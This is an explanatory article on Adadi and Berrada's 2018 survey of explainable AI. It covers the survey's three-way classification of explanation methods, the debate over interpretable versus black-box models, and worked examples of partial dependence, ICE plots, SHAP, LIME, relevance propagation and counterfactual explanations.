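# The Classification of Explainability Methods in Adadi and Berrada's 2018 Survey

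## The survey and the purpose of its classification

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on methods that let people understand how an AI system reaches its outputs. Much of it deals with black-box models, whose path from input to output people cannot follow, either because the calculation is too complex or because the owner keeps it secret. Most such models come from machine learning. A training algorithm uses many past cases with known outcomes, such as loan applications and whether each borrower repaid, to produce a model that predicts the outcome of a new case. A small machine-learning model may fit on an index card. A deep neural network may contain millions of numbers, few of which mean anything alone, and even the engineers who built it cannot tell from them why it produced a given output. In *Machine Learning Interpretability*, Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso (2019)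 relay the rule of thumb that a system has become a black box once people find it easier to run experiments on it than to understand it.

When a bank's model refuses someone a loan, knowing the reason could help them prepare a stronger application or contest a decision based on a mistake, as Zachary Lipton points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. People also had reason to distrust credit scores. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points between three large US credit bureaus. Such a gap can cost tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage.

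By 2018, journalists and researchers had reported problems more serious than a refused loan. ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether an offender will reoffend, and found that it rated black people who did not reoffend as high risk twice as often as white people who did not. Guidotti and colleagues also retell the case of a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, presumably because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care might have withheld that treatment from them. COMPAS was opaque because its owner kept it secret. The wolf and pneumonia models had learned patterns that nobody intended, which a good accuracy score does not reveal.

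The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, added legal pressure for explainability. Guidotti and colleagues read its clauses on automated decisions as creating, to some extent, a right to "meaningful explanations of the logic involved", but they acknowledge that legal scholars disagreed about the scope of this right.

### How Adadi and Berrada made the survey

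Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada, of Sidi Mohammed Ben Abdellah University in Fez, Morocco, published *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* in the journal IEEE Access on 16 September 2018. They meant it as an entry point for researchers and practitioners new to the field. Existing reviews each covered one aspect of the subject, such as the evaluation of explanations or the explanation of neural networks, and Adadi and Berrada wanted to cover all of it.

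Adadi and Berrada searched six databases (Scopus, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Google Scholar, CiteSeer and ScienceDirect) and the preprints on arXiv. They paired words such as "interpretable", "explainable", "transparency" and "black box" with general terms for AI or with particular techniques, such as "deep learning" and "decision tree". They then followed the references in the papers they found, and the later papers that cited them. This gave 381 papers from 2004 to 2018. They mainly discuss those that are highly cited or cover a topic well.

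A search like this finds work that uses the expected words, but the field's terminology was unsettled. Adadi and Berrada observe that terms like "understandable" and "intelligible" depend on who is doing the understanding, and that none is precise enough to formalise. Following references recovers some of the work the search misses. The start date still excludes older work, including a 1996 method by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik for extracting decision trees from trained neural networks, which later researchers treat as a precursor to their own methods.

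The survey arranges these papers along four axes: methods of explanation, how to evaluate an explanation, the person who receives it, and whether a system needs to explain at all or only to predict well. The classification that made the survey well known covers the first axis and has its own criteria. These criteria are easy to confuse with the survey's four axes. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a later review, describes the classification itself as having four main axes.

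Evaluation was the least studied axis. Carvalho and colleagues report from the survey that only 5% of the papers studied how to assess explanation methods, which would be about nineteen papers if the figure refers to the full 381. Researchers were developing explanation methods much faster than they were evaluating them. A method's place in the classification describes how it works, but in 2018 there was seldom research on how well it worked.

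Adadi and Berrada draw on findings from psychology and philosophy about what people want from an explanation. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect one or two causes in reply. A refused applicant, for example, wants to know why the answer was no instead of yes. Few of the papers in the survey's corpus drew on this research.

Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, was a prominent skeptic of the need for explanations. He argued that people are not very good at explaining their own decisions either, and that a system can be judged by its outputs over time. Adadi and Berrada partly agree. Explanations require money and effort, and they think the need for them depends on how opaque the system is and how much harm an error does. An advertising system needs little explanation, but a system that diagnoses patients needs much more.

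Adadi and Berrada give four overlapping reasons for explanation where it is worthwhile: to justify a decision to the people it affects, to control the system by catching its faults, to improve it, and to discover something new from what it has learned. In the loan case, the applicant wants justification, while the bank's engineers want control and improvement. The survey's example of discovery is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that plays far better than any person and whose strategies people would like to learn. Zerilli (2022), who cites the survey on this point, observes that most research has gone into justification.

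### The three criteria

The survey classifies explainability methods by three criteria, each with two categories. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) summarises these criteria as the complexity of the model, the scope of the explanation and its dependence on the model used.

| Criterion | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the model | **Intrinsic**: the model is simple or structured enough for people to understand directly | **Post-hoc**: a separate procedure produces the explanation after training |
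| Scope | **Global**: the explanation covers how the model behaves over all its inputs | **Local**: the explanation covers why the model gave one particular output |
| Dependence on the model | **Model-specific**: the technique works for only one kind of model, usually because it uses the model's internal structure | **Model-agnostic**: the technique works for any model, because it needs only inputs and outputs |

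A bank that scores applicants by adding up a few weighted factors has an intrinsically interpretable model, and the list of weights is a global explanation of it. If the bank used a neural network instead, it could explain one refusal by changing the income or debt on that application a little at a time and seeing when the prediction changes. This explanation is post-hoc because it is produced after the network has been trained, local because it concerns one applicant, and model-agnostic because it doesn't require looking inside the network.

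The scope criterion relates most directly to the reasons for explaining. Adadi and Berrada note that people who demand justification usually want the reasons for a particular outcome, not a description of the general logic behind all decisions. A local explanation provides those reasons. A global explanation suits decisions about whole populations, such as a policy that responds to trends in drug use.

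### Where the distinctions came from

None of the three pairs was new in 2018. In an essay first circulated in 2016, Lipton had divided work on interpretability into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model. Lipton treated these as two competing ideas of what "interpretable" means. A post hoc explanation may be useful without revealing the model's mechanism, and Lipton compared this to the way people may reach decisions by one process and explain them by another. Adadi and Berrada used this distinction between two meanings of a word to classify techniques.

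Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made the case for model-agnostic methods in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. The usual approach at the time was to build an interpretable model from the start. They argued that this restricts the choice of model, often reduces accuracy, and ties the user to one kind of explanation. If the explanation is separate from the model, a company can replace the model without retraining the staff who read the explanations, and it can compare two candidate models using the same kind of explanation. As an illustration, they applied one technique to two models that judge whether a sentence is positive, a simple statistical model that works on single words and a neural network. For the sentence "This is not bad.", the technique explained each model's verdict with a short bar chart of words and their weights. For the network, both "not" and "bad"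 counted in favour of a positive verdict, because the two words together make the sentence positive. Ribeiro and colleagues also conceded that where law or ethics requires an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable however well someone explains it afterwards.

The origin of the distinction between global and local is less certain. Guidotti and colleagues appear to take it from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who called for a more rigorous science of interpretability in 2017. They call a model globally interpretable when a person can follow the entire reasoning that leads to every possible outcome, and locally interpretable when a person can understand only the reasons for a specific decision.

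Guidotti and colleagues had most of these distinctions in hand in their own survey, which came out shortly before Adadi and Berrada's, and they organised them quite differently. They sort the literature first by the problem that a researcher is trying to solve. Let b be the black box and D a set of data. They define four problems:

- *Model explanation* means finding a procedure f such that f(b, D) = c, where c is a model that people can understand as a whole and that imitates b.
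- *Outcome explanation* has the same form, but c need only make sense of b's decision on one record, such as a single refused application.
- *Inspection* produces no second model. It returns a picture or a text that shows something about how b behaves, for example a curve of the predicted risk as the applicant's income rises.
- *Transparent box design* leaves b out altogether. The task is to learn an understandable model directly from D.

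In the first two problems, fidelity measures how well c imitates b by comparing their predictions, whereas accuracy compares a model's predictions with the truth. If the bank's black box wrongly refuses a group of good borrowers, a faithful imitation should refuse them too, because its purpose is to show what the black box does.

After sorting methods by the problem they address, Guidotti and colleagues sort them by the form of the explanation (such as a decision tree or a set of rules), the type of black box they can explain, and the type of data. Arya and colleagues describe this scheme as limited to post-hoc explanation of black boxes, but it also includes transparent box design. Adadi and Berrada thought that Guidotti and colleagues concentrated on mechanisms and ignored matters such as evaluation, and that their technical detail made it hard to get a quick view of the field.

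The complaint about detail is fair if the reader is a newcomer, but the two schemes also suit different tasks. Someone who needs to explain one refusal by a credit model can look up outcome explanation in Guidotti and colleagues' survey and find a list of candidate methods. Adadi and Berrada's three short questions are more useful to someone who has just read about a new method and wants to classify it.

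Adadi and Berrada's contribution was to ask those questions separately and apply them across a large literature. Earlier authors tended to combine them. Ribeiro and colleagues present model-agnostic explanation as the alternative to interpretable models and describe it as extracting post-hoc explanations by treating the model as a black box, which makes "post-hoc" and "model-agnostic" a single idea. Guidotti and colleagues use the distinction between global and local to separate their first problem from their second, and use it again within their fourth. When the questions are separate, a method can be post-hoc without being model-agnostic. Grad-CAM, for example, explains a trained neural network one image at a time by highlighting the parts of the image that most influenced its answer, but it needs access to the network's internals and so cannot explain every kind of model. Carvalho and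 colleagues list a group of such methods for neural networks, and a scheme with only interpretable models and model-agnostic explanations would have no category for them.

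## Intrinsically interpretable models and post-hoc explanation

The first criterion in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* is based on the premise that the more complex a model is, the harder it is for people to interpret. A developer can therefore either build an intrinsically interpretable model or build whatever model predicts best and add a post-hoc explanation. Adadi and Berrada consider the first approach sufficient when a model with few parts is accurate enough for the task, but they expect developers to need the second for more complicated prediction problems.

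### Models that people can read

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this card and refuses anyone who scores 2 or more:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Past default | 2 |
| High debt | 1 |
| Five years or more in the same job | −1 |

An applicant with a past default, high debt and six years in the same job scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant can check the sum and see that paying down the debt would lower the score to 1 and reverse the decision. The card is the whole model, so no separate explanation is needed.

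A loan officer could write such a card from experience, but SLIM (supersparse linear integer models), one of the survey's examples, learns it from data. It looks for a card that makes few errors and uses few factors, with small whole numbers as points. Whole numbers are easy for people to add, but they make the search hard for a computer because there are so many combinations to consider. With ten possible factors and points from −5 to 5, there are about 26 billion possible cards. Rudin, Chen and colleagues note in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that medicine and criminal justice typically use such scores because people can memorise them.

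Another of the survey's examples, the Bayesian rule list, is a chain of if-then rules that the user reads from the top until one applies. A bank's list might put the risk of default at 40% for anyone who has defaulted before, at 25% for anyone else with both high debt and a new job, and at 5% for the rest. The second rule combines two facts, which the card cannot do because it adds one point for high debt whatever the applicant's job. The method is called Bayesian because the algorithm starts by giving short lists higher probability, then revises those probabilities using the data.

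The survey's third example is a generalised additive model, which replaces fixed points with curves. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, write its prediction from the inputs x₁ to xₖ as

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

A person can view each g as a curve on a graph, such as the risk of death at each age. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so no such set of graphs exists. Newer additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs.

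In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model of this kind to the records of pneumonia patients and found the asthma pattern that Lipton describes. Adadi and Berrada report the same pattern in a neural network from the mid-1990s, which at first appeared much more accurate than classical statistical methods. Researchers discovered the network's asthma pattern only after extensive testing. In the additive model, the pattern appears as a single term that lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma, which a doctor can spot and correct.

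In the same paper, the additive model predicted deaths about as accurately as the black-box models that Caruana and colleagues tried, which combined many decision trees. The asthma pattern did not lower the measured accuracy of any of these models, because the asthma patients in the records had died less often.

### Explaining a complex model afterwards

The simplest post-hoc method in the survey is a surrogate model. A bank with a neural network could run 10,000 past applications through it and record the outputs. The bank would then train a small decision tree to predict those outputs, ignoring whether the borrowers repaid, and read the tree in place of the network.

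The tree is useful only as far as its decisions match the network's. Suppose the bank runs both on 100 new applications and they agree on 90. The tree then has a fidelity of 90%, and it misdescribes the network on the other 10. The bank can find those 10 by comparing the outputs, but an applicant who sees only the tree cannot tell whether their case is among them.

A high figure can also be misleading. If the network approves 90 of the 100 applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone also has a fidelity of 90%, but it explains none of the refusals. The two models may also agree on a case for different reasons. The tree may refuse an applicant because of a past default, while the network does so because of high debt, which often accompanies default. Adadi and Berrada acknowledge that no theory guarantees that a simple surrogate represents the complex model.

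Rudin and colleagues think ProPublica made an error of this kind with COMPAS, the secret score used to predict reoffending. ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and inferred that race mattered to COMPAS itself, beyond its connection with age and criminal history. This does not follow, since an approximation may use race as a stand-in for something else. ProPublica's finding about unequal error rates did not rely on this approximation, because it came from comparing the actual scores with what offenders later did.

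### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop SLIM, made the best-known case against post-hoc explanation in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). One of her arguments, which Leblanc quotes in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023), is that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any explanation simpler than the black box must therefore be wrong somewhere.

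This argument is strongest against surrogates, which are meant to stand in for the whole model, and weaker against explanations with a narrower scope. For example, the statement "The network would have approved this application if the debt had been 2,000 euros lower" reveals very little about how the network works, but it can be exactly true, and the bank can check it by running the network again with the lower debt.

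Partial explanations have a different weakness, which Rudin and colleagues illustrate with an estate agent pricing a house. An agent who explained prices the way Grad-CAM explains images would say the price came from the roof and backyard, without saying how. An interpretable agent would compare the roof and backyard with those of similar houses and show the calculation.

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily costs accuracy. To see what is at issue, it helps to look at how Rudin and colleagues describe the training of an interpretable model f on n past cases z₁ to zₙ. The algorithm minimises

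(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · Penalty(f)

The first part is the average error, and the second is a penalty for being hard to interpret. C sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to reduce that penalty. For the loan card, the penalty could be the number of factors. If C were 0.01, adding a factor would be worthwhile only if it cut the error rate by more than one percentage point.

Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model cannot have a lower average error on the same data than the best model overall. Rudin and colleagues accept that very small models nearly always lose some accuracy. But they claim that for many problems a large number of different models have almost the same error, and that the larger this group is, the more likely it is to include an interpretable model. Their main example is COMPAS, which can require more than 130 variables.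 Typing errors in these variables have affected people's scores, yet COMPAS seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses only a couple of variables.

They also argue that interpretability improves accuracy in practice, because developers who can read a model notice faults in their data and fix them. The asthma case shows how this could happen, although the benefit there would be safer decisions about future patients rather than a better score on the old records.

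Rudin and colleagues limit their case for interpretable models to decisions with serious consequences. Like Adadi and Berrada, they exempt advertising, and they also exempt uses where a person can easily check the output. They concede that interpretable models can be much harder to build. According to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), many practitioners remain unwilling to give up the accuracy of a black-box model and prefer to explain the model afterwards.

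### What interpretability costs in accuracy

The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model depends heavily on the data. Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, in which each column, such as income or age, means something by itself. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They tuned each model extensively, in 68,500 runs overall, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on such data. This does not rule out a trade-off on average or on particular datasets.

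In a larger benchmark, interpretable models did perform worse on average. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tested 16 models on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. Their study was not about interpretability, but it included a linear model and an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a later version of the kind of additive model that Caruana and colleagues used. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. The table gives the results for five of the models after tuning. The last column shows how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset was than the listed model's, on average.

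| Model | Type | Elo | Best method's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Black box (boosted trees) | 1475 | 7.8% |
| XGBoost | Black box (boosted trees) | 1409 | 9.4% |
| EBM | Interpretable (additive) | 1236 | 15.0% |
| Random forest | Black box (many averaged trees) | 1150 | 15.9% |
| Linear model | Interpretable | 882 | 31.4% |

These ratings imply that the EBM would beat the random forest about 62% of the time and lose to CatBoost about 80% of the time. A model can lose often but by small margins, so the last column matters more to a bank. Suppose an EBM is shown pairs of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid, and correctly rates the defaulter as riskier in 80% of pairs. A model with 15% less error would be right in 83%. Those three percentage points could be worth a lot of money to a large lender, but would matter much less to a hospital that wants to catch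 the next asthma problem. The choice of interpretable model matters even more, since the EBM's lead over the linear model is larger than CatBoost's lead over the EBM.

Additive models fare better when they are compared with neural networks alone. Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that compared the two on a total of 430 datasets. The original researchers judged the network better on 27% of the datasets, the additive model better on 19%, and the two equivalent on 9%, with no clear verdict on the rest. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more inputs. But the median dataset had only 1,400 cases, and most of the networks whose depth was reported had a single hidden layer, so the review has little bearing on modern deep learning.

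An interpretable model can also take more work to train. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very small models took significantly longer to train. On tasks that sort cases into two classes, such as repaid or defaulted, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best. A bank would have to try several interpretable models on its own data and compare them with a black box to learn how much performance, if any, it would lose by using an interpretable one.

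Images and language provide the strongest objection to Rudin's argument, because a single pixel means almost nothing and the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, "This is not bad", an additive model of single words has to give "bad" the same negative weight as it does everywhere else. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of additive models, which lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination. Decision trees perform worse than neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features.

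Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on such data. They propose making the networks themselves interpretable, for example by having a network classify a picture by its resemblance to known examples, and they cite several such image networks that lose no accuracy. But they distinguish models whose calculations people can follow in full from those people can follow only in part, and these networks belong to the second group. So for images, Rudin's claim about accuracy holds only if "interpretable" has a weaker meaning than it does for a loan card.

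### Where the two routes overlap

Even on tabular data, whether a model counts as interpretable depends partly on its size. A decision tree twenty yes-or-no questions deep can have more than a million endpoints. A person can follow one applicant's path through it but cannot take in the whole tree. Conversely, Adadi and Berrada note that people can explain a single-layer neural network from its weights. The survey's distinction between interpretable models and those that need post-hoc explanation therefore depends on the reader as well as on the model's type and size, because a statistician can understand models that a loan applicant cannot.

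Attention weights are more contested. Many neural networks, including the Transformers behind today's language models, use attention. As the network processes a word or part of an image, it gives each part of the input a weight, and parts with larger weights contribute more to the next step. The weights are part of the model's calculation, and the survey gives an attention-based image model as an example of an intrinsically interpretable model. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) still lists attention weights in Transformers as intrinsic, alongside linear models and decision trees.

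Leblanc instead treats attention as an explanation technique that leaves open how the network used the inputs it weighted heavily. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace had gone further in 2019. Their paper *Attention is not Explanation* showed that very different attention weights can often lead to the same prediction, in which case the weights can hardly be the reason for it. Attention weights come from inside the model, but that alone does not make them a readable account of it. The points and the sum on the loan card are the entire calculation, whereas attention weights are one step among many in a Transformer, and the other steps remain opaque.

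The survey's two categories do not exclude each other, because "intrinsic" describes a model and "post-hoc" describes a procedure. Gambetti and colleagues point out that post-hoc methods also work on interpretable models.

Leblanc argues that developers should use both interpretable models and post-hoc explanation. People cannot tell from the loan card alone how often the point for high debt decides the outcome, which past borrowers most influenced the points, or whether the card treats groups fairly, because a harmless-looking factor may be closely connected with race or sex. Post-hoc analysis can answer such questions. The interpretable model gives people something to check the analysis against, and a simpler model needs less simplification to explain. Leblanc offers this mainly as an argument and calls for experiments to test it, but cites one study in which different methods of ranking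 a model's inputs disagreed less when the model had fewer of them.

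## The scope of an explanation and its dependence on the model

The survey's other two criteria concern how many of a model's outputs an explanation covers, and whether producing it requires access to the model's internals. A model small enough to check by hand shows how both work. Suppose a model predicts the benefit of a drug from two facts about a patient, the dose d and whether the patient carries a certain gene:

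f(d, gene) = d for patients without the gene

f(d, gene) = −d for patients with the gene

A positive number means that the drug helps, and a negative number means that it harms. Half of the patients carry the gene.

### An average over patients and a curve for each one

The partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is a common global explanation. To draw one for the drug, an analyst sets every patient's dose to the same value d, leaves their genes as they are, runs the model and averages the outputs over all N patients:

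PD(d) = (1/N) Σ f(d, geneᵢ)

The analyst then repeats this for other doses. In the drug model, half of the patients contribute d to the sum and half contribute −d, so

PD(d) = (1/N) · [(N/2) · d + (N/2) · (−d)] = 0

at every dose. The plot is a flat line, as if the dose made no difference to anyone.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot leaves out the averaging and draws one line per patient. In the drug model, each line has a slope of +1 or −1 depending on the patient's gene, and their average is the flat line. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced these plots in a paper whose title also begins *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rises by 5 per unit of one input when a second input is positive, and falls by 5 when that second input is negative. For a black-box model trained on these cases, the partial dependence plot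 suggested no meaningful association, while the individual lines clearly rose or fell.

They found a milder version of the problem in real data on Boston house prices. In a model that predicted the median price in each neighbourhood, the average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, but some neighbourhoods' curves rose with age and others fell. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested an explanation, because predicted prices rose with age where homes had more rooms than the median and fell where they had fewer.

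The flat line for the drug is accurate as an average. If a health ministry gave everyone the same dose, the model would predict no net benefit at any dose. But a ministry that tested for the gene first could treat only the patients whom the drug helps, and a reader could not learn this from the plot. Adadi and Berrada recommend global explanations for decisions about whole populations, but this population-level decision needs more detail than the global plot contains.

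Partial dependence has another weakness when inputs are related. If doctors give children small doses, the average at a high dose still includes predictions for children on adult doses, a combination that may not appear in the training data. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, note that individual curves have the same weakness. They describe a later method, accumulated local effects, which reduces it by adding up small changes in the prediction near real cases. This method would not solve the problem in the drug example, because changes of +1 and −1 cancel just as the outputs do.

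### Four levels of scope

*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* divides the global and local categories further, which gives four levels of scope:

- An explanation of the *whole model* covers how it reaches all its decisions. For the drug model, this is the two-line formula.
- An explanation of *part of a model* covers how one component affects predictions, such as a single row of points on the loan card.
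- An explanation of a *group of predictions* covers similar cases together, such as all patients with the gene.
- An explanation of a *single prediction* covers one patient.

An analyst who draws a separate partial dependence plot for each group of patients recovers both effects, a line of d for those without the gene and −d for those with it. But the analyst has to know which groups to choose, and with dozens of inputs may need something like Goldstein and colleagues' coloured curves to find the input that matters.

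Adadi and Berrada consider global interpretability hard to achieve once a model has many parameters (the numbers it learns in training). They think people find local explanations easier to understand. Carrillo and colleagues add that global methods for complex models often explain the model only part by part. They also suggest starting with explanations of single predictions and building up to groups of predictions, then to the whole model.

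*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes a method of this kind called GLocalX, which starts with many if-then rules, each explaining one prediction, and merges rules that cover similar cases until a small set remains. For the drug, merging could leave one rule for each gene group, whereas averaging the patients' slopes would give zero again. A global explanation built from local ones therefore depends on how the analyst combines them. Deriving a local explanation from a global one is easier, since anyone who understands the whole model can explain any one of its predictions.

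The same technique can also have more than one scope. *VINE* (2019), a paper on visualising black-box models, suggests that ICE plots are perhaps nominally local, because each curve belongs to one case. Carrillo and colleagues list them as both local and global. One patient's curve is local, but all the curves viewed together show the model's behaviour across the data.

### Querying the model or reading it

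An analyst can find a patient's slope in the drug model without seeing the formula, by comparing its outputs at two doses. For a patient without the gene, the model returns 1 at a dose of 1 and 2 at a dose of 2, so the slope is (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. For a patient with the gene, it returns −1 and −2, so the slope is −1. This method is model-agnostic because it works on any model that accepts a dose and returns a number. An analyst who has the formula can instead read the slope from the sign in front of d, but this is model-specific because a neural network has no such sign.

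*Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023) formally defines model-specific and model-agnostic explainers. The only difference is that a model-specific explainer also receives the model's parameters.

Two queries give the average slope between two doses, but only the formula shows for certain that the line is straight. If the drug became harmful to everyone above a dose of 5, an analyst who had tried only doses of 1 and 2 would miss the harm. More queries reduce this risk but take more computing time.

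SHAP, a widely used method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, exists in both forms. It takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. Each input's share is the change in the prediction when that input becomes known, averaged over the possible orders in which the inputs could become known. Until an input is known, SHAP fills it in with values from other cases.

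For a patient who lacks the gene and takes a dose of 2, the model predicts 2. If the average dose in each gene group is 1, the average prediction is 0. Learning the dose first leaves the prediction at 0, because the two gene groups cancel, and then learning the gene raises it to 2. Learning the gene first raises the prediction to 1, and then learning the dose raises it to 2. Averaged over the two orders, the dose contributes (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and the gene contributes (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, which add up to the prediction of 2.

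The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs, so the general version of SHAP estimates these values from a sample of queries. Other versions use the structure of a particular kind of model, such as decision trees. In Bodria and colleagues' approximate timings on one dataset, the general version took 3 seconds to explain one black box of combined trees, while the tree version took 0.2 seconds to explain another. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two models, and on a second dataset both versions took about 0.002 seconds. Carrillo and colleagues list slowness and explanations that vary with the sample as disadvantages of model-agnostic methods.

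### LIME

The best-known local, model-agnostic method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME explains one prediction with a surrogate model that needs to imitate the black box only near that case. *Annexe 3* of the guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, notes that surrogates can generally provide either local or global explanations.

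To explain a black box b's output for an input x, LIME creates random variations z of x and runs b on each of them. It then looks for a simple model g, usually a linear one, that minimises

Σ π(z) · (b(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for variations closer to x, so errors near x count for more. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps the number of inputs in the explanation small. This resembles the formula for training an interpretable model, but g has to match the black box's outputs instead of the true outcomes.

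The result depends on what counts as close. Suppose LIME explains the prediction for a patient without the gene, and its random variations include some patients with it. If these receive a share w of the total weight, and doses vary equally in both groups, the slope that LIME reports for the dose is

(1 − w) · (+1) + w · (−1) = 1 − 2w

LIME gives the correct slope of 1 when w = 0, a slope of 1/2 when w = 1/4, and a slope of 0 when w = 1/2, which is the same flat line as the partial dependence plot. A local explanation can therefore have the same error as a global one if its neighbourhood is too wide.

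Because LIME samples at random, two runs on the same patient may give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. One variant, DLIME, avoids the randomness by taking the neighbours from the training data.

Bodria and colleagues tested LIME on three models for each of two tabular datasets. Its surrogates closely matched the models' outputs, with an average fidelity of at least 0.96 in all six tests. The researchers also removed the inputs that LIME ranked as important and measured how far the effect on the model matched the ranking. LIME's averages ranged from 0.03 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Its surrogates thus matched the models' outputs much better than they identified the inputs the models relied on.

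### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues published in 2015, explains a single prediction of a neural network by working backwards through it. A network is made of layers of units, and each unit combines results from the layer before. The method starts with the output and divides it among the units of the last layer in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, and continues until it reaches the inputs.

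The shares, called relevance, follow a conservation rule: each layer's total relevance equals the output.

Σ R(inputs) = … = Σ R(last layer) = f(x)

Suppose a network predicts a benefit of 10 from a patient's dose and age, using two units that contribute 6 and 4. If two thirds of the first unit's result came from the dose, 4 of its 6 points go to the dose and 2 to age. If a quarter of the second unit's result came from the dose, 1 of its 4 points goes to the dose and 3 to age. The dose and age each get 5 points, which add up to 10. The total may not match the prediction exactly, because some versions of the method add a small correction to avoid dividing by numbers near zero.

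Adadi and Berrada contrast relevance propagation with sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output changes when an input changes. The slope in the drug model is a sensitivity. For a patient on a dose of 3, a slope of +1 means that one more unit would raise the prediction by 1, but it does not show how much each input contributed to the current prediction of 3. Relevance propagation does, but it requires every weight in the network and the output of every neuron, so it cannot explain a model that can only be queried.

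### Flexibility and fidelity

Adadi and Berrada describe a trade-off between model-agnostic and model-specific techniques. They say that model-agnostic techniques are flexible but lose fidelity because they rely on surrogate models. Model-specific techniques explain the model directly and so more accurately, but they restrict the choice of model. For example, a hospital that requires relevance propagation has to use a neural network, even if another kind of model predicts better.

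The claim about fidelity fits LIME but is too broad. Partial dependence plots and individual curves are computed directly from the black box's outputs, without a surrogate. They can mislead through averaging or unrealistic cases, but they accurately reflect what the model computes. Access to a model's internals does not guarantee fidelity. Carrillo and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Qi and colleagues, who observed that heat maps made from a network's internals sometimes fail to reflect how the network reached its answer.

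### Four families of technique

Most of the papers that Adadi and Berrada reviewed concern model-agnostic techniques, which they sort into four families:

- *Visualisation* shows the model's behaviour, usually as a picture, such as a partial dependence plot. The survey also places surrogate models here, including LIME.
- *Knowledge extraction* puts what a network has learned into a simpler form. In model distillation, for example, engineers train a small model to reproduce a large one's outputs. They first did this to save computing time.
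- *Influence methods* estimate how much each input or component matters, often by changing it and recording the effect. One way to measure an input's importance is to shuffle its values among the cases and see how much accuracy drops.
- *Example-based explanation* uses particular cases, such as a typical past patient who received the same prediction.

The families overlap. A decision tree trained on a network's outputs counts as visualisation because it is a surrogate, and as knowledge extraction because it is a distilled model.

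Example-based explanation includes two different techniques. One selects prototypes, which are typical cases from the data. Prototypes alone encourage people to overgeneralise, so the MMD-critic method adds "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. In data on a drug, for example, a prototype might be an adult on a medium dose, and a criticism might be one of the few children.

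The other technique is the counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change to a case that would alter the decision. The earlier statement about a loan applicant's debt being 2,000 euros lower is an example. Suppose a clinic approves treatment only when the predicted benefit is at least 2. For a patient without the gene on a dose of 1.5, the counterfactual is a dose of 2. For a patient with the gene, no positive dose would work, and the only counterfactual left is not having the gene, which the patient cannot change. Bodria and colleagues describe DiCE, a method that lets users rule out impossible changes and offers several alternatives. Carrillo and colleagues warn that the changed case may be unlike any in the data, where the model's output is unreliable.

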